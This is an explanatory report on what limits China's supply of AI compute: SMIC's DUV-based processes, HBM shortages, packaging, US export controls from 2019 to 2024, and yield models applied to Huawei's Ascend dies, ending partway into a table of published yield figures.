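# Yield, wafer capacity and market share: what limits China's supply of AI compute

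## What AI accelerators are made of and who makes the parts in China

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic behind AI, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers use thousands of accelerators to train and run models, and call the resulting computing power "compute". The American company Nvidia designs the best-known accelerators. China's leading designer is Huawei, the telecommunications and phone company, which sells a line called Ascend.

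Making an AI accelerator takes several companies. Huawei designs the circuits, a second firm manufactures them in silicon, a third supplies the memory, and others assemble the parts. Each firm has its own output, suppliers and difficulties with US export controls, so China's supply of compute depends on several industries.

People use "chip" to mean both a single piece of silicon and the complete packaged device, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes. The piece of silicon is called a die, and the packaged device is the accelerator, which now typically holds several dies. Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, which do the calculating. It comes in two versions with different memory. The 950PR carries 128 GB of a type particular to Huawei, and the 950DT carries up to 144 GB of a type that is two and a half times as fast.

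### From drawing to die

HiSilicon, Huawei's in-house design company, designs the Ascend line along with processors for phones, servers and network equipment. Huawei's domestic competitors include Cambricon, Biren and MetaX, which specialise in accelerators, and the internet companies Baidu and Alibaba, which design their own (Alibaba through its subsidiary T-Head).

Chip designers draw and check their layouts with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Huawei cannot buy it from Synopsys or Cadence, two American firms that are among the main suppliers. It has still shipped several processors while cut off from Western design tools, according to STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*. They took apart one of these, the Kirin 9030 phone processor, at the laboratory of the research firm SemiAnalysis. They found that it uses a single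 library of standard cells, the ready-drawn blocks from which engineers assemble a circuit, while the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC offers two for a comparable process. They attribute the narrower selection to a smaller customer base and to the constraints on Chinese design software.

The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that makes dies to other firms' designs. TSMC is the world's leading foundry, and Huawei was one of its largest customers until late 2020. China's most advanced foundry is SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation). According to STEEL Team and colleagues, SMIC is now licensing its two newest processes to a second Chinese group, Hua Hong, on the government's instructions and against SMIC's preference.

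A foundry works on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 mm across, and builds all the dies on a wafer together. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, the mask, onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer, deposit new material and polish the surface flat for the next layer. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, put SMIC's 7 nm process at more than 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical. When the wafer is finished, testers touch each die with fine probes to check whether it works, and a saw or laser cuts the wafer apart. Only the dies that pass go on to packaging.

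Foundries label each generation of manufacturing with a length, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The label now names a class of process rather than a measurement, and the classes differ mainly in how many transistors fit into a square millimetre. SMIC's newest process, N+3, has been called both 5 nm and 7 nm, so reports of Chinese "5 nm chips" and "7 nm chips" may refer to the same factory line. On the Kirin 9030, STEEL Team and colleagues measured gates 57 nm apart, the tightest wires 32.5 nm apart, and a density of 113.4 million transistors per mm². That is slightly more than the 107.7 million of N6, a late TSMC process in the 7 nm class, and they class N+3 as a third-generation 7 nm process. Three years earlier, Patel and colleagues had described the upcoming N+3 as a "5nm" process and thought a density of more than 130 million possible.

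According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950's logic dies are made on the N+3 process. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, uses a TSMC process with about 224 million transistors per mm², roughly twice the density of N+3.

### Printing fine patterns with the wrong light

SMIC trails on density largely because it relies on older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. These print with 193 nm light, TechPowerUp reports, which blurs fine detail more than the 13.5 nm light of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of EUV machines, had been unable to get a licence to send SMIC one since 2019, according to Nikkei reporting cited by the trade site Telecoms.com in *China's biggest chipmaker added to Entity List*. China is trying to build its own EUV machines, but Epoch AI does not expect it to succeed until after 2030.

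That leaves DUV and a set of techniques called multiple patterning. The quantity to watch is pitch, the distance from one line to the next. A single DUV exposure reaches its limit at a pitch of roughly 80 nm. To go below it, a foundry can expose the same layer several times with shifted masks, or it can use spacers, which work like this:

1. The machine prints a set of temporary lines at a pitch it can manage.
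2. A thin film coats the lines, and an etching step strips the film from every flat surface, so that it survives only as a wall on each side of each line.
3. Another step removes the temporary lines. Two walls now stand where one line stood, and the pitch has halved.

A second round on top of the first halves the pitch again. Engineers call one round self-aligned double patterning and two rounds self-aligned quadruple patterning. After *n* rounds, a starting pitch *P* becomes *P*/2ⁿ. STEEL Team and colleagues concluded from cross-sections that the fins of SMIC's N+3 transistors, which stand about 32 nm apart, most likely began as lines 128 nm apart, four times the final pitch. The next wiring layers up, at 38 and 40 nm, are consistent with one round, since half of 80 is 40. The tightest wires, at 32.5 nm, are too close together for one round and appear to have needed two. TSMC's N6 gets similar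 density with its tightest wires at around 40 nm, a pitch that one round can produce.

SMIC was using this route to ship chips from its first 7 nm-class process, N+1, by 2022. In 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and confirmed that SMIC had made its processor on the second generation of that process, using multiple patterning, according to James in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*.

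Multiple patterning with DUV machines takes more masks and more steps, which creates more chances for one pattern to be slightly misaligned with the last. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president, told Bloomberg that DUV machines could produce 5 nm-class dies with fourfold patterning, but slowly, at very high cost and with a risk of low yield, according to Asia Times. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2023 that doing without EUV would raise the lithography cost of a 5 nm-class process by 55–60%. Lithography makes up about 30% of the total cost, so the whole process would cost about 20% more, before counting any extra defective dies. Asia Times also reported that SMIC charged customers 40–50% more than TSMC for similar technology. The two figures may not conflict, because prices also include margins and the cost of failed dies.

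STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that SMIC's likely next DUV node, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per mm², but only if SMIC extends quadruple patterning to more layers and tightens several other dimensions at the same time. They consider each step plausible, but the combination harder than anything SMIC has done so far.

### Memory, packaging and the finished system

A logic die can't do useful work until data reaches it, so most leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Stacking fits a lot of memory into a small area, and the stack's very wide connection moves data far faster than memory mounted elsewhere on a circuit board can.

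The South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix are two of the main producers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In China, CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), the country's largest memory manufacturer, and the smaller XMC are only beginning to produce it in volume. Huawei has adapted by using its scarce HBM in the 950DT version of its chip. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR version uses something closer to the cheaper memory in phones, because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows its memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

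HBM needs thousands of tiny wires between the stack and the logic die, more than a circuit board can carry. Advanced packaging therefore mounts the logic dies and the memory side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring and no transistors. Lithography machines cannot print a die much larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more silicon also use the interposer to join several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM. The Ascend 950's two dies are much smaller than the lithography limit, and smaller than the roughly 665 mm² dies of its predecessor, the 910C, probably because smaller dies are more likely to be free of defects.

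JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and Huatian are China's largest contract packaging companies, and SJ Semiconductor specialises in denser packaging. Their role in the supply chain is growing because Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, while SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to density. Epoch AI concludes that most of the gain has to come from larger dies and more dies per package. Packaging failures are also expensive because they can ruin good logic dies and memory together.

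The last step is assembly into servers and racks, where Huawei's approach differs most from Nvidia's. Nvidia links 72 accelerators in one rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascends across 16 racks with copper and optical cables. Huawei uses more chips to compensate for the lower performance of each one.

Chinese-branded accelerators can contain foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled both, and some of the stock was smuggled.

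### Export controls, 2019 to 2024

The US imposed export controls in stages, each affecting a different part of the supply chain. The first stage restricted Huawei's purchases of American goods, including design software. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on May 16, 2019, and added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates, including HiSilicon, to the Entity List. Anyone supplying a listed organisation with items under US export jurisdiction needs a licence, and the bureau said it would presume against granting one.

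Huawei could still send its designs abroad to TSMC for fabrication until 2020, when the United States closed that route with the foreign direct product rule. The rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The first version, on May 15, covered items that Huawei had designed or produced. The second, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), took effect on August 17 and dropped that condition. According to JD Supra, it covered even off-the-shelf products if the seller knew they were going to Huawei. The text expressly includes wafers, "whether finished or unfinished", according to Covington's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to US Technology Abroad* (2020).

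Restrictions on fabrication inside China followed on December 18, 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) listed SMIC and ten related companies, including SJ Semiconductor. The bureau would presume denial for equipment "uniquely required" to make semiconductors at 10 nm and below, including EUV, and would judge everything else case by case. The word "uniquely" exempted a lot of equipment from the presumption of denial, because most of the machines that etch, deposit and clean at 7 nm can plausibly also serve a 28 nm line. Patel and colleagues reported in 2023 that SMIC was buying such machines for 28 nm production and using them for 7 nm.

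The rule of October 7, 2022 shifted US export controls from named companies to whole categories of goods. It restricted sales to China of finished accelerators above set performance levels, computers containing them, and tools for making advanced dies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It also restricted the help that Americans could give to advanced factories in China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which it could legally sell there. They had the same computing power as the A100 and H100 but slower links between accelerators. Two more rules followed in October 2023. One reset the performance limits and extended the licence requirement to more countries to make circumvention harder. The other restricted more manufacturing tools.

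Those tools include some DUV machines when the buyer is one of a limited number of advanced factories, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). The Dutch government began its own licensing on September 1, 2023, starting with the NXT:2000i and later models, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement*. This did not cover the older 1980i, which TSMC had used to take its 7 nm process past 100,000 wafers a month. The Dutch government extended licensing to the 1970i and 1980i on September 7, 2024. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) calls this a technical change because the company would now apply to the Dutch government for those licences instead of the US government.

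The United States did not restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China until its rule of December 2, 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security observed that Chinese accelerators "rely upon imported HBM" and restricted any HBM that delivers more than 2 GB per second for each square millimetre of its area, a threshold that every stack then in production exceeded. Companies had until December 31 to comply, and Chinese firms had stockpiled foreign HBM beforehand. The restriction covers HBM sold on its own, while HBM already installed in an accelerator falls under the limits for accelerators. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), the same package added controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. It also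 changed the definition of advanced DRAM to include stacked memory, so the equipment controls also apply to Chinese factories that make HBM.

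## Being able to make a chip and being able to supply compute

Debates about Chinese chips often confuse capability, which is whether a Chinese foundry can make a die of a given class at all, with supply, which is how many accelerators Chinese firms can produce, at what cost and by what date. Doug O'Laughlin, who writes about semiconductors at Fabricated Knowledge, gave an extreme example in ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023). He said that "anyone" with a PhD could build a 2 nm chip atom by atom. Doing so would demonstrate capability without adding to a country's compute.

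Huawei illustrates the gap between being able to make a chip and being able to supply compute. In September 2026, it brought its Ascend roadmap forward and admitted in the same presentation that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### The 2023 phone processor

On August 29, 2023, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. SMIC had made the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, on N+2, its second 7 nm-class process. Three weeks later, Representative Darrell Issa told Raimondo at a House hearing that the phone was proof of China's "seven nanometer capability". Raimondo answered that the department had no evidence that China could manufacture 7 nm "at scale", according to the US Congress transcript. Both could be right, because a country may be able to make a 7 nm chip without being able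 to supply it in large numbers.

The phone was good evidence of SMIC's capability. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that SMIC's earlier 7 nm-class dies went into cryptocurrency miners and were easier to make because they lacked the dense on-chip memory of a phone processor. The Kirin was a complete phone processor with a built-in 5G modem, and Huawei was selling it. Some of the surprise in Washington was still misplaced, because foundries can reach this class with DUV machines and China had only recently lost access to some of them, as van Gerven pointed out in *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale*.

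Volume was much harder to judge from a phone. Some commentators put SMIC's yield at 10%. Patel and colleagues called that figure nonsense in 2023, citing favourable remarks from sources in China, the clean look of the transistors in TechInsights' images, and how little performance varied between phones, though they admitted that none of this was conclusive. CSIS's industry sources put the yield at roughly 50%. Hudson Institute's *Mate 60 Pro Proves American Export Bans Are Working* put it below 50%, perhaps as low as 15%, and also cited an 85% fall in SMIC's operating profit. The profit figure is weak evidence about one process because it covers the whole company in a year of weak demand for chips.

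Estimates of wafer output were just as imprecise. CSIS calculated that 35,000 wafers a month, with 550 phone dies on each and no defects, would be enough for 231 million phones a year. But 35,000 was SMIC's target for the factory. One of CSIS's sources said that SMIC's two advanced factories together ran at about that level and used only a third of that capacity for 7 nm. With a third of the wafers and a 50% yield, the total would be about 38 million phones a year.

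Later shipments fit the smaller number better. ITC.ua reports that Huawei's HiSilicon shipped 7 million phone processors in the last quarter of 2023, and Sohail reports 8 million for the next quarter in *Huawei HiSilicon shipped 8 million smartphone chipsets in Q1 2024*. That is about 30 million a year, though the counts may include some older processors. SMIC was therefore producing phone chips at scale within months of Raimondo's answer.

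Huawei's shipments of AI accelerators have been far below estimates of China's potential output. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that 30,000 wafers a month at 50% yield could support more than 10 million dies the size of Nvidia's H100 each year. CSIS also estimated "perhaps 10 million" AI chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) counted 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, many of them with dies from TSMC.

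The 10 million was a statement about what the wafers could support, so it isn't a failed forecast. But many readers took it as a measure of Chinese AI capacity, and for that it needed several more premises:

- SMIC would have to give all those wafers to accelerators. In practice it gave Ascend a fairly small share, because phone processors made better business.
- A 50% yield would have to hold for much larger dies. Epoch AI calculates that a defect density that leaves 70% of 137 mm² phone dies working would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working.
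- Each die would have to become one accelerator, although Huawei's 910C uses two.
- Memory would have to be available. The 2023 article dealt with this in a sentence, observing that no export control yet covered the equipment for making HBM.

### The supply equation

The premises fit into one equation. For accelerators made in a year:

*A* = min(*W* × *D* × *Y* ÷ *k*, *M*) × *P*

- *W* is the number of wafers the foundry finishes for accelerators that year.
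- *D* is the number of dies on each wafer.
- *Y* is the die yield, the share of those dies that work well enough to sell.
- *k* is the number of logic dies in each accelerator.
- *M* is the number of accelerators that the year's memory supply can equip.
- *P* is the packaging yield, the share of assembled accelerators that work.

The "min" means "the smaller of". The foundry's good dies are enough for one number of accelerators and the memory is enough for another, and the firm can assemble only the smaller number. It then loses a few in assembly.

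A die count can overstate the number of accelerators unless it is divided by *k*, the number of dies in each accelerator. Huawei obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that these are enough for 800,000 single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million two-die 910Cs, or 1.85 million accelerators in total.

*P* is outside the brackets because a packaging failure wastes both dies and memory. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% in its estimate of Huawei's memory stockpile, so a million complete sets of parts would become 800,000 accelerators. A higher packaging yield raises output whether dies or memory are scarce.

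Domestic compute is then *A* multiplied by the performance of each accelerator, which analysts usually express relative to Nvidia's H100. A million weak accelerators can add less compute than a few hundred thousand strong ones.

### Multiplying, and taking the smaller

Most of the terms multiply, so moderate losses combine into a large one. Suppose a manufacturer loses 20% at each of four steps: some wafers break or go wrong in processing, some dies fail their tests, some packages fail, and some finished accelerators fail in the server. Only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, of the potential output survives. Improvements compound too. If the manufacturer raises the yield of every step from 80% to 90%, 66% survives, and output grows by 60% from the same number of wafers.

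Under the "smaller of" rule, increasing the supply of one component raises output only if that component is the scarcer one. In 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if there were enough memory for all of its dies. They expected China's own HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. On those numbers, if SMIC doubled its yield, Huawei would have dies for more than 10 million accelerators but could still finish 300,000 at most. A 10% increase in memory would give it 10% more accelerators.

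Memory is the binding constraint in this example, meaning that its shortage limits total output and more of any other input adds nothing. Memory supply would have to grow about seventeenfold before dies ran short instead. Anyone arguing that SMIC's progress will raise China's AI output therefore needs evidence that a shortage of dies is limiting Huawei's output.

The rule needs two qualifications. Surplus dies can be stored, so a foundry that makes too many this year may be adding to next year's output. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make dies for about 1.5 million Ascends in 2025 and Huawei to leave some of the Ascends unfinished for lack of HBM. Designers can also change which parts an accelerator needs, so *M* depends on which accelerator the firm decides to build. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, five times the 300,000, and half of them are 950PRs, which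 probably use no HBM.

### Yearly output and installed stock

*A* is a flow, so many accelerators per year. AI developers run their models on a stock, the accelerators already sitting in data centres. At the end of a year:

compute available = compute installed at the start + domestic output + legal imports + smuggled devices − devices retired + capacity rented abroad

Rented capacity is the odd one out, because it doesn't accumulate. A developer can use it only while the contract lasts.

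Confusing the flow of new chips with the installed stock exaggerates the effect of both raising and stopping production. Suppose a country has 3 million accelerators installed and makes 1 million a year. If it doubles production, it ends the year with 5 million instead of 4 million, a gain of 25%. If production stops, the 3 million keep running. A large part of China's stock is foreign. In 2023 Patel and colleagues expected the country to hold more than a million Nvidia devices by the end of 2024, all of them at least as good as the A100, the generation before the H100. Their later figures for Huawei add up to about 1.3 million Ascends for 2024 and 2025 combined. Two years of Huawei's output would therefore have been roughly equal to what China was expected to have bought from Nvidia, counting devices and ignoring their performance.

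A stockpile of parts can make a year's chip production look more sustainable than it is. Huawei's 2024 and 2025 output drew on stockpiled TSMC dies and on some 13 million stacks of HBM that Chinese buyers had collected, enough memory for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its stockpile in 2026. After that, output depends on what suppliers can deliver each year.

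Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator, so a production line that opens in the autumn adds almost nothing to that year's total.

### Two thought experiments

A hypothetical factory processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with 100 large 5 nm-class dies. At a yield of 5%, each wafer gives five good dies. If an accelerator needs two dies, the factory can supply 300,000 accelerators a year, before packaging losses and assuming plentiful memory. At a yield of 80%, it could supply 4.8 million.

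A yield of 5% would be ruinous for phone chips, but AI accelerators could bear it, painfully. CSIS uses a price of $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer, and a 5 nm-class wafer would probably cost more. Even at $10,000, with 550 phone dies to a wafer and a 5% yield, each good die would cost about $360. By comparison, CSIS cites an estimate that Apple paid TSMC $46 for a 5 nm processor. The accelerator's two dies would cost $4,000, but the device might sell for $20,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for the Ascend 950DT. Governments can also cover losses. By CSIS's arithmetic, $4.2 billion a year would buy all 35,000 wafers a month that SMIC planned to make.

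Low yield therefore doesn't necessarily mean low supply, and Hudson's 15% could not by itself show that the export bans were working. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argued in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that even with a "paltry 20%" yield, SMIC could produce millions of Ascends, because foreign companies keep selling it equipment to process more wafers. In the imaginary factory, 2 million accelerators at 20% yield would take about 17,000 wafers a month. A foundry with enough machines can make up for bad yield, provided it has no more valuable use for the wafers.

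A country whose foundries could make unlimited perfect logic dies but that had no memory would produce no accelerators, because *A* is zero when *M* is zero. Judged only by a teardown of its logic dies, the country would appear fully capable. Even years of improvements to the dies would not let it produce accelerators until it received some memory. No real country is in quite this position, and Huawei's 950PR is one way around a shortage of HBM.

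### Why a first working process still matters

Capability still matters, because without a working process *Y* is zero, and no quantity of wafers or memory can make up for it. The United States also defined its 2020 controls on SMIC by a process class, 10 nm. By that standard, the Mate 60 Pro showed that the controls had failed, however many phones Huawei sold.

The stronger argument is that yield on a new process usually starts low and rises as engineers learn what goes wrong, which they can do only by running wafers. SMIC's yield was reportedly 50% in 2023, compared with 76% for TSMC in its first year of 7 nm production, also without EUV. Phone chips are good for learning because their dies are small and they sell in large numbers. Patel and colleagues compared Huawei's role at SMIC to Apple's at TSMC, that of a large early customer whose orders pay for the learning. According to CSIS,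 designers of AI chips tend to adopt a process about two years after phone makers do, when defects are rarer.

SMIC's record since then supports the argument. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) confirmed the successor process, N+3, in a Huawei phone in December 2025. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950PR, which uses the same process, was in mass production by the first quarter of 2026. The gap between the phone and the AI chip was months instead of the usual two years, and the 950's smaller dies probably helped. This would have been hard to predict for anyone who had dismissed the 2023 phone as a stunt.

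In this way, SMIC learns to run machines that it mostly buys abroad. CSIS experts said in 2023 that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment in a 7 nm factory. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted by ChinaTalk at the time, argued that China would eventually have to learn to build lithography machines itself, starting from generations that the industry left behind decades ago. He worried that the phone would distract Chinese leaders from that slower work.

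Experience also does not carry over completely from one process to the next. According to 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because SMIC uses DUV multiple patterning to print such closely spaced wires.

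## Yield: how many dies on a wafer work

Yield, the *Y* in the supply equation, is the number about Chinese chipmaking that appears most often in the news. Since late 2024, reports and rumours have put it between 20% and 70% for SMIC's advanced processes. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because equally clean factories can have a yield of 20% on a large AI die and 70% on a phone die.

### What a yield figure counts

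Line yield is the share of started wafers that finish production. If SMIC starts 1,000 wafers and scraps 50 because they broke or had serious processing errors, its line yield is 95%, regardless of how many dies on the other 950 work. Die yield (*Y* in the supply equation) is the share of finished dies that work, and packaging yield (*P*) is the share of assembled accelerators that work. The equation has no separate term for line yield because *W* counts only finished wafers.

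Journalists usually use "yield" to mean die yield, though they rarely say so. In February 2025 the Financial Times defined yield as "the percentage of functional chips made on its production line", as quoted by the hardware site Wccftech. "Chip" there could mean a single die or a finished accelerator such as Huawei's 910C, which has two logic dies.

For packages that contain two dies, the packaging firm pairs only dies that have passed their tests. If it paired untested dies at random, the chance that both worked would be the die yield squared, so with a 35% yield, both dies would work in only 12% of packages.

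### Defects and die area

The simplest yield model assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random, independently of one another, and that a single one kills a die. If *D* is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area in square centimetres, an average die catches *D* × *A* defects. The chance that it catches none is

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

This is the Poisson model. In it, doubling the area of a die squares its yield, so 70% becomes 49%, and 20% becomes 4%.

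Large dies also leave room for fewer candidates on each wafer. Engineers estimate the number with

dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² ÷ 4*S* − π*d* ÷ √(2*S*)

where *d* is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and *S* is the die's area in square millimetres. The subtraction removes the incomplete dies around the rim. Real counts run a little lower, because the saw needs gaps between dies and the outermost few millimetres of a wafer are unusable.

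The running example for the Ascend 950 starts from an Epoch AI illustration that assumes 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin 9020 phone dies work. Solving the Poisson formula for defect density gives *D* = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per cm². The table applies that density and half that density to larger dies on a 300 mm wafer.

| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield at 0.26 | Good dies | Yield at 0.13 | Good dies |
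|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 | 84% | 384 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 | 59% | 85 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 | 42% | 34 |

An Ascend 950 needs two logic dies, so a wafer with 50 good ones supplies 25 accelerators before any packaging losses.

The 0.26 is an assumption. Nobody outside SMIC has published a measurement. The Kirin 9020 is made on the older N+2 process, while the 950 is made on N+3. The newer process could produce more defects because it is harder, or fewer because SMIC has had more practice.

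Halving the defect density turns each yield into its square root, which helps large accelerator dies far more than small phone dies. SMIC would get 20% more working phone dies from a wafer, about 70% more Ascend 950 dies, and 2.4 times as many 910C dies.

### When defects cluster

Real defects tend to bunch together. A scratch crosses several neighbouring dies, or a machine processes one edge of the wafer badly. The negative binomial model allows for this with a clustering parameter, α:

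yield = (1 + *D* × *A* ÷ α)^(−α)

A small α means heavy clustering. As α grows, the formula turns into the Poisson one. Engineers often use a value of around 2.

If α is 2, the defect density has to be about 0.285 to give the same 70% yield for the phone die. The 910C's yield is then 26% instead of 18%, which gives 21 good dies per wafer instead of 14. The 950's yield rises less, from 35% to 41%, which gives 58 good dies per wafer instead of 50.

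Clustering raises yield more for large dies than for small ones because so many large dies would otherwise be hit. In the Poisson model, the 80 dies on a 910C wafer share about 139 defects, enough to kill every die if the defects were spread evenly. When defects cluster, more of them fall on dies that are already dead, so more of the other dies escape. Phone dies average only about a third of a defect each, so few are hit more than once even without clustering.

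Even an exact figure for SMIC's phone-chip yield would therefore leave its accelerator yield uncertain. A reasonable assumption about how defects cluster changes the estimated output of the 910C by half.

### How repeated exposures add defects

Each manufacturing step can drop a particle on the wafer or leave a line slightly ragged. In the Poisson model, the defect density of the whole process is the sum of what each step contributes.

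SMIC's 7 nm process has more than 60 lithography layers. Suppose for simplicity that 60 exposures cause all the defects, and that each causes the same number. Each then contributes 0.0043 defects per cm². If a denser process needs 20 more exposures of the same quality, the defect density rises from 0.26 to 0.35 per cm². The phone die's yield falls from 70% to 62%, and the Ascend 950's falls from 35% to 25%, a loss of almost a third of the good AI dies.

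Unlike stray particles, misalignment can cause defects across much of a wafer at once. SMIC has to place successive patterns on top of one another to within a few nanometres, and N+3's tightest wires are only 32.5 nm apart. STEEL Team and colleagues list greater sensitivity to misalignment among the drawbacks of that spacing. A shift within tolerance does little harm, but a larger one can make wires touch each other or miss their contacts. Tom's Hardware warns that yield in the wiring layers "can collapse abruptly" once a process exceeds those tolerances.

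The Poisson formula cannot describe such a collapse, because the failures are neither random nor independent. Yield engineers usually multiply its result by a separate factor for systematic errors. That factor is close to 1 on a mature process, but on a new one systematic errors may reduce yield more than random defects do, and then even small dies have low yields.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

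The Ascend 950 carries about 800 mm² of logic. Huawei could in principle have made that as one very large die, as two, or as four. At 0.26 defects per cm², the choice changes output several times over:

| Logic dies per accelerator | Area of each | Die yield | Good dies per wafer | Accelerators per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 mm² | 12% | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 400 mm² | 35% | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 200 mm² | 59% | 181 | 45 |

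Smaller dies leave more of a wafer usable because each defect ruins less good silicon. The same wafer would yield only seven 910C accelerators, each with two dies of about 665 mm². Epoch AI links the switch to smaller dies with Huawei's move from TSMC's dies to SMIC's, since a large die is riskier on a less mature process.

Four dies do even better in the table, which omits the drawbacks of splitting a chip. Each die needs circuits along its edge to exchange data with its neighbours, and these circuits take up silicon and use power. A package with more parts also has more joints that can fail.

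Die size also explains why TechInsights appeared to reverse its view. In March 2026, it accepted in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* that N+3 could make a phone processor, but predicted low yields on much larger data-centre dies and judged the process unsuitable for them. Huawei was already mass-producing the 950PR on N+3. In May, TechInsights suggested in *The $100 Billion Question* that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese firms reasonable yields and large volumes. Both judgments fit the table, which gives eight accelerators per wafer when each uses one large die and 25 when each uses two smaller ones.

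### Selling dies that partly work

AI accelerators can tolerate some of the defects that we have so far assumed would ruin a die, because most of the die consists of copies of the same computing core. If a defect hits one core, the maker can switch it off and sell the die with the remaining cores. Nvidia does this with the H100. According to the company's specifications, the die has 144 basic computing blocks, and the main version ships with 132 of them enabled.

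To see how much this can help, take an imaginary 400 mm² die with 24 cores that fill three-quarters of its area. The remaining quarter, which holds the memory controllers and connections, has to be perfect. At 0.26 defects per cm²:

- If all 24 cores must work, the yield is 35%.
- If 23 are enough, it is 63%.
- If 22 are enough, it is 74%.

The maker would sell every die as a 22-core product, including the perfect ones, giving up 8% of each die's computing power. But it could sell about 106 dies per wafer instead of 50, which would nearly double the computing power per wafer at the same defect rate.

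Actual gains in yield depend on the layout, and some defects, such as a short circuit in the power supply, disable more than one core. Published yields are also harder to interpret because a designer can raise the yield by relaxing the specification, and an outsider may credit the foundry for the increase.

### Published yields, from 20% to 70%

The reported yields for Huawei's accelerators come from a few anonymous sources, and other outlets have repeated them widely. In November 2024, TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* put the 910C's yield at 20%, citing a Taiwanese newspaper that had cited Reuters. Three months later, the Financial Times reported that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips was close to 40%, up from 20% about a year before, according to two people with knowledge of the matter.

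Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, give a 40% yield for the 910C on SMIC's N+2 process. They also report that the Ascend line had made a profit for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for a 60% yield, which TrendForce describes as the industry standard for similar chips.

The 40% yield figure for the 910C may not reflect SMIC's production alone. TrendForce treated the device as made entirely by SMIC, but a later teardown of one found TSMC dies. If the figure covered all 910Cs, TSMC's lower defect rate may have raised it.

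Tom's Hardware cited a December 2025 Bloomberg report of a 20% yield for Cambricon's 590 and 690 accelerators, and compared it with as much as 60% for TSMC's 2 nm process. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) identifies SMIC's N+2 capacity as the limit on Cambricon's growth, so the 20% yield is probably for the same process as Huawei's 40%.

The highest figure, a 5 nm yield of 60–70% at SMIC, is a 2025 rumour from Fixed Focus Digital, an account on the Chinese social network Weibo. Sohail, in *SMIC's Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*, also relays a reply from a tipster on X, who said an unnamed source in China called the claim invented. The claim doesn't specify which die it covers, so the figure would be unusable even if it were true.

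| Yield | Device and process | Date | Original source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Huawei 910C | Nov 2024 | Reuters, at second hand | Not given |
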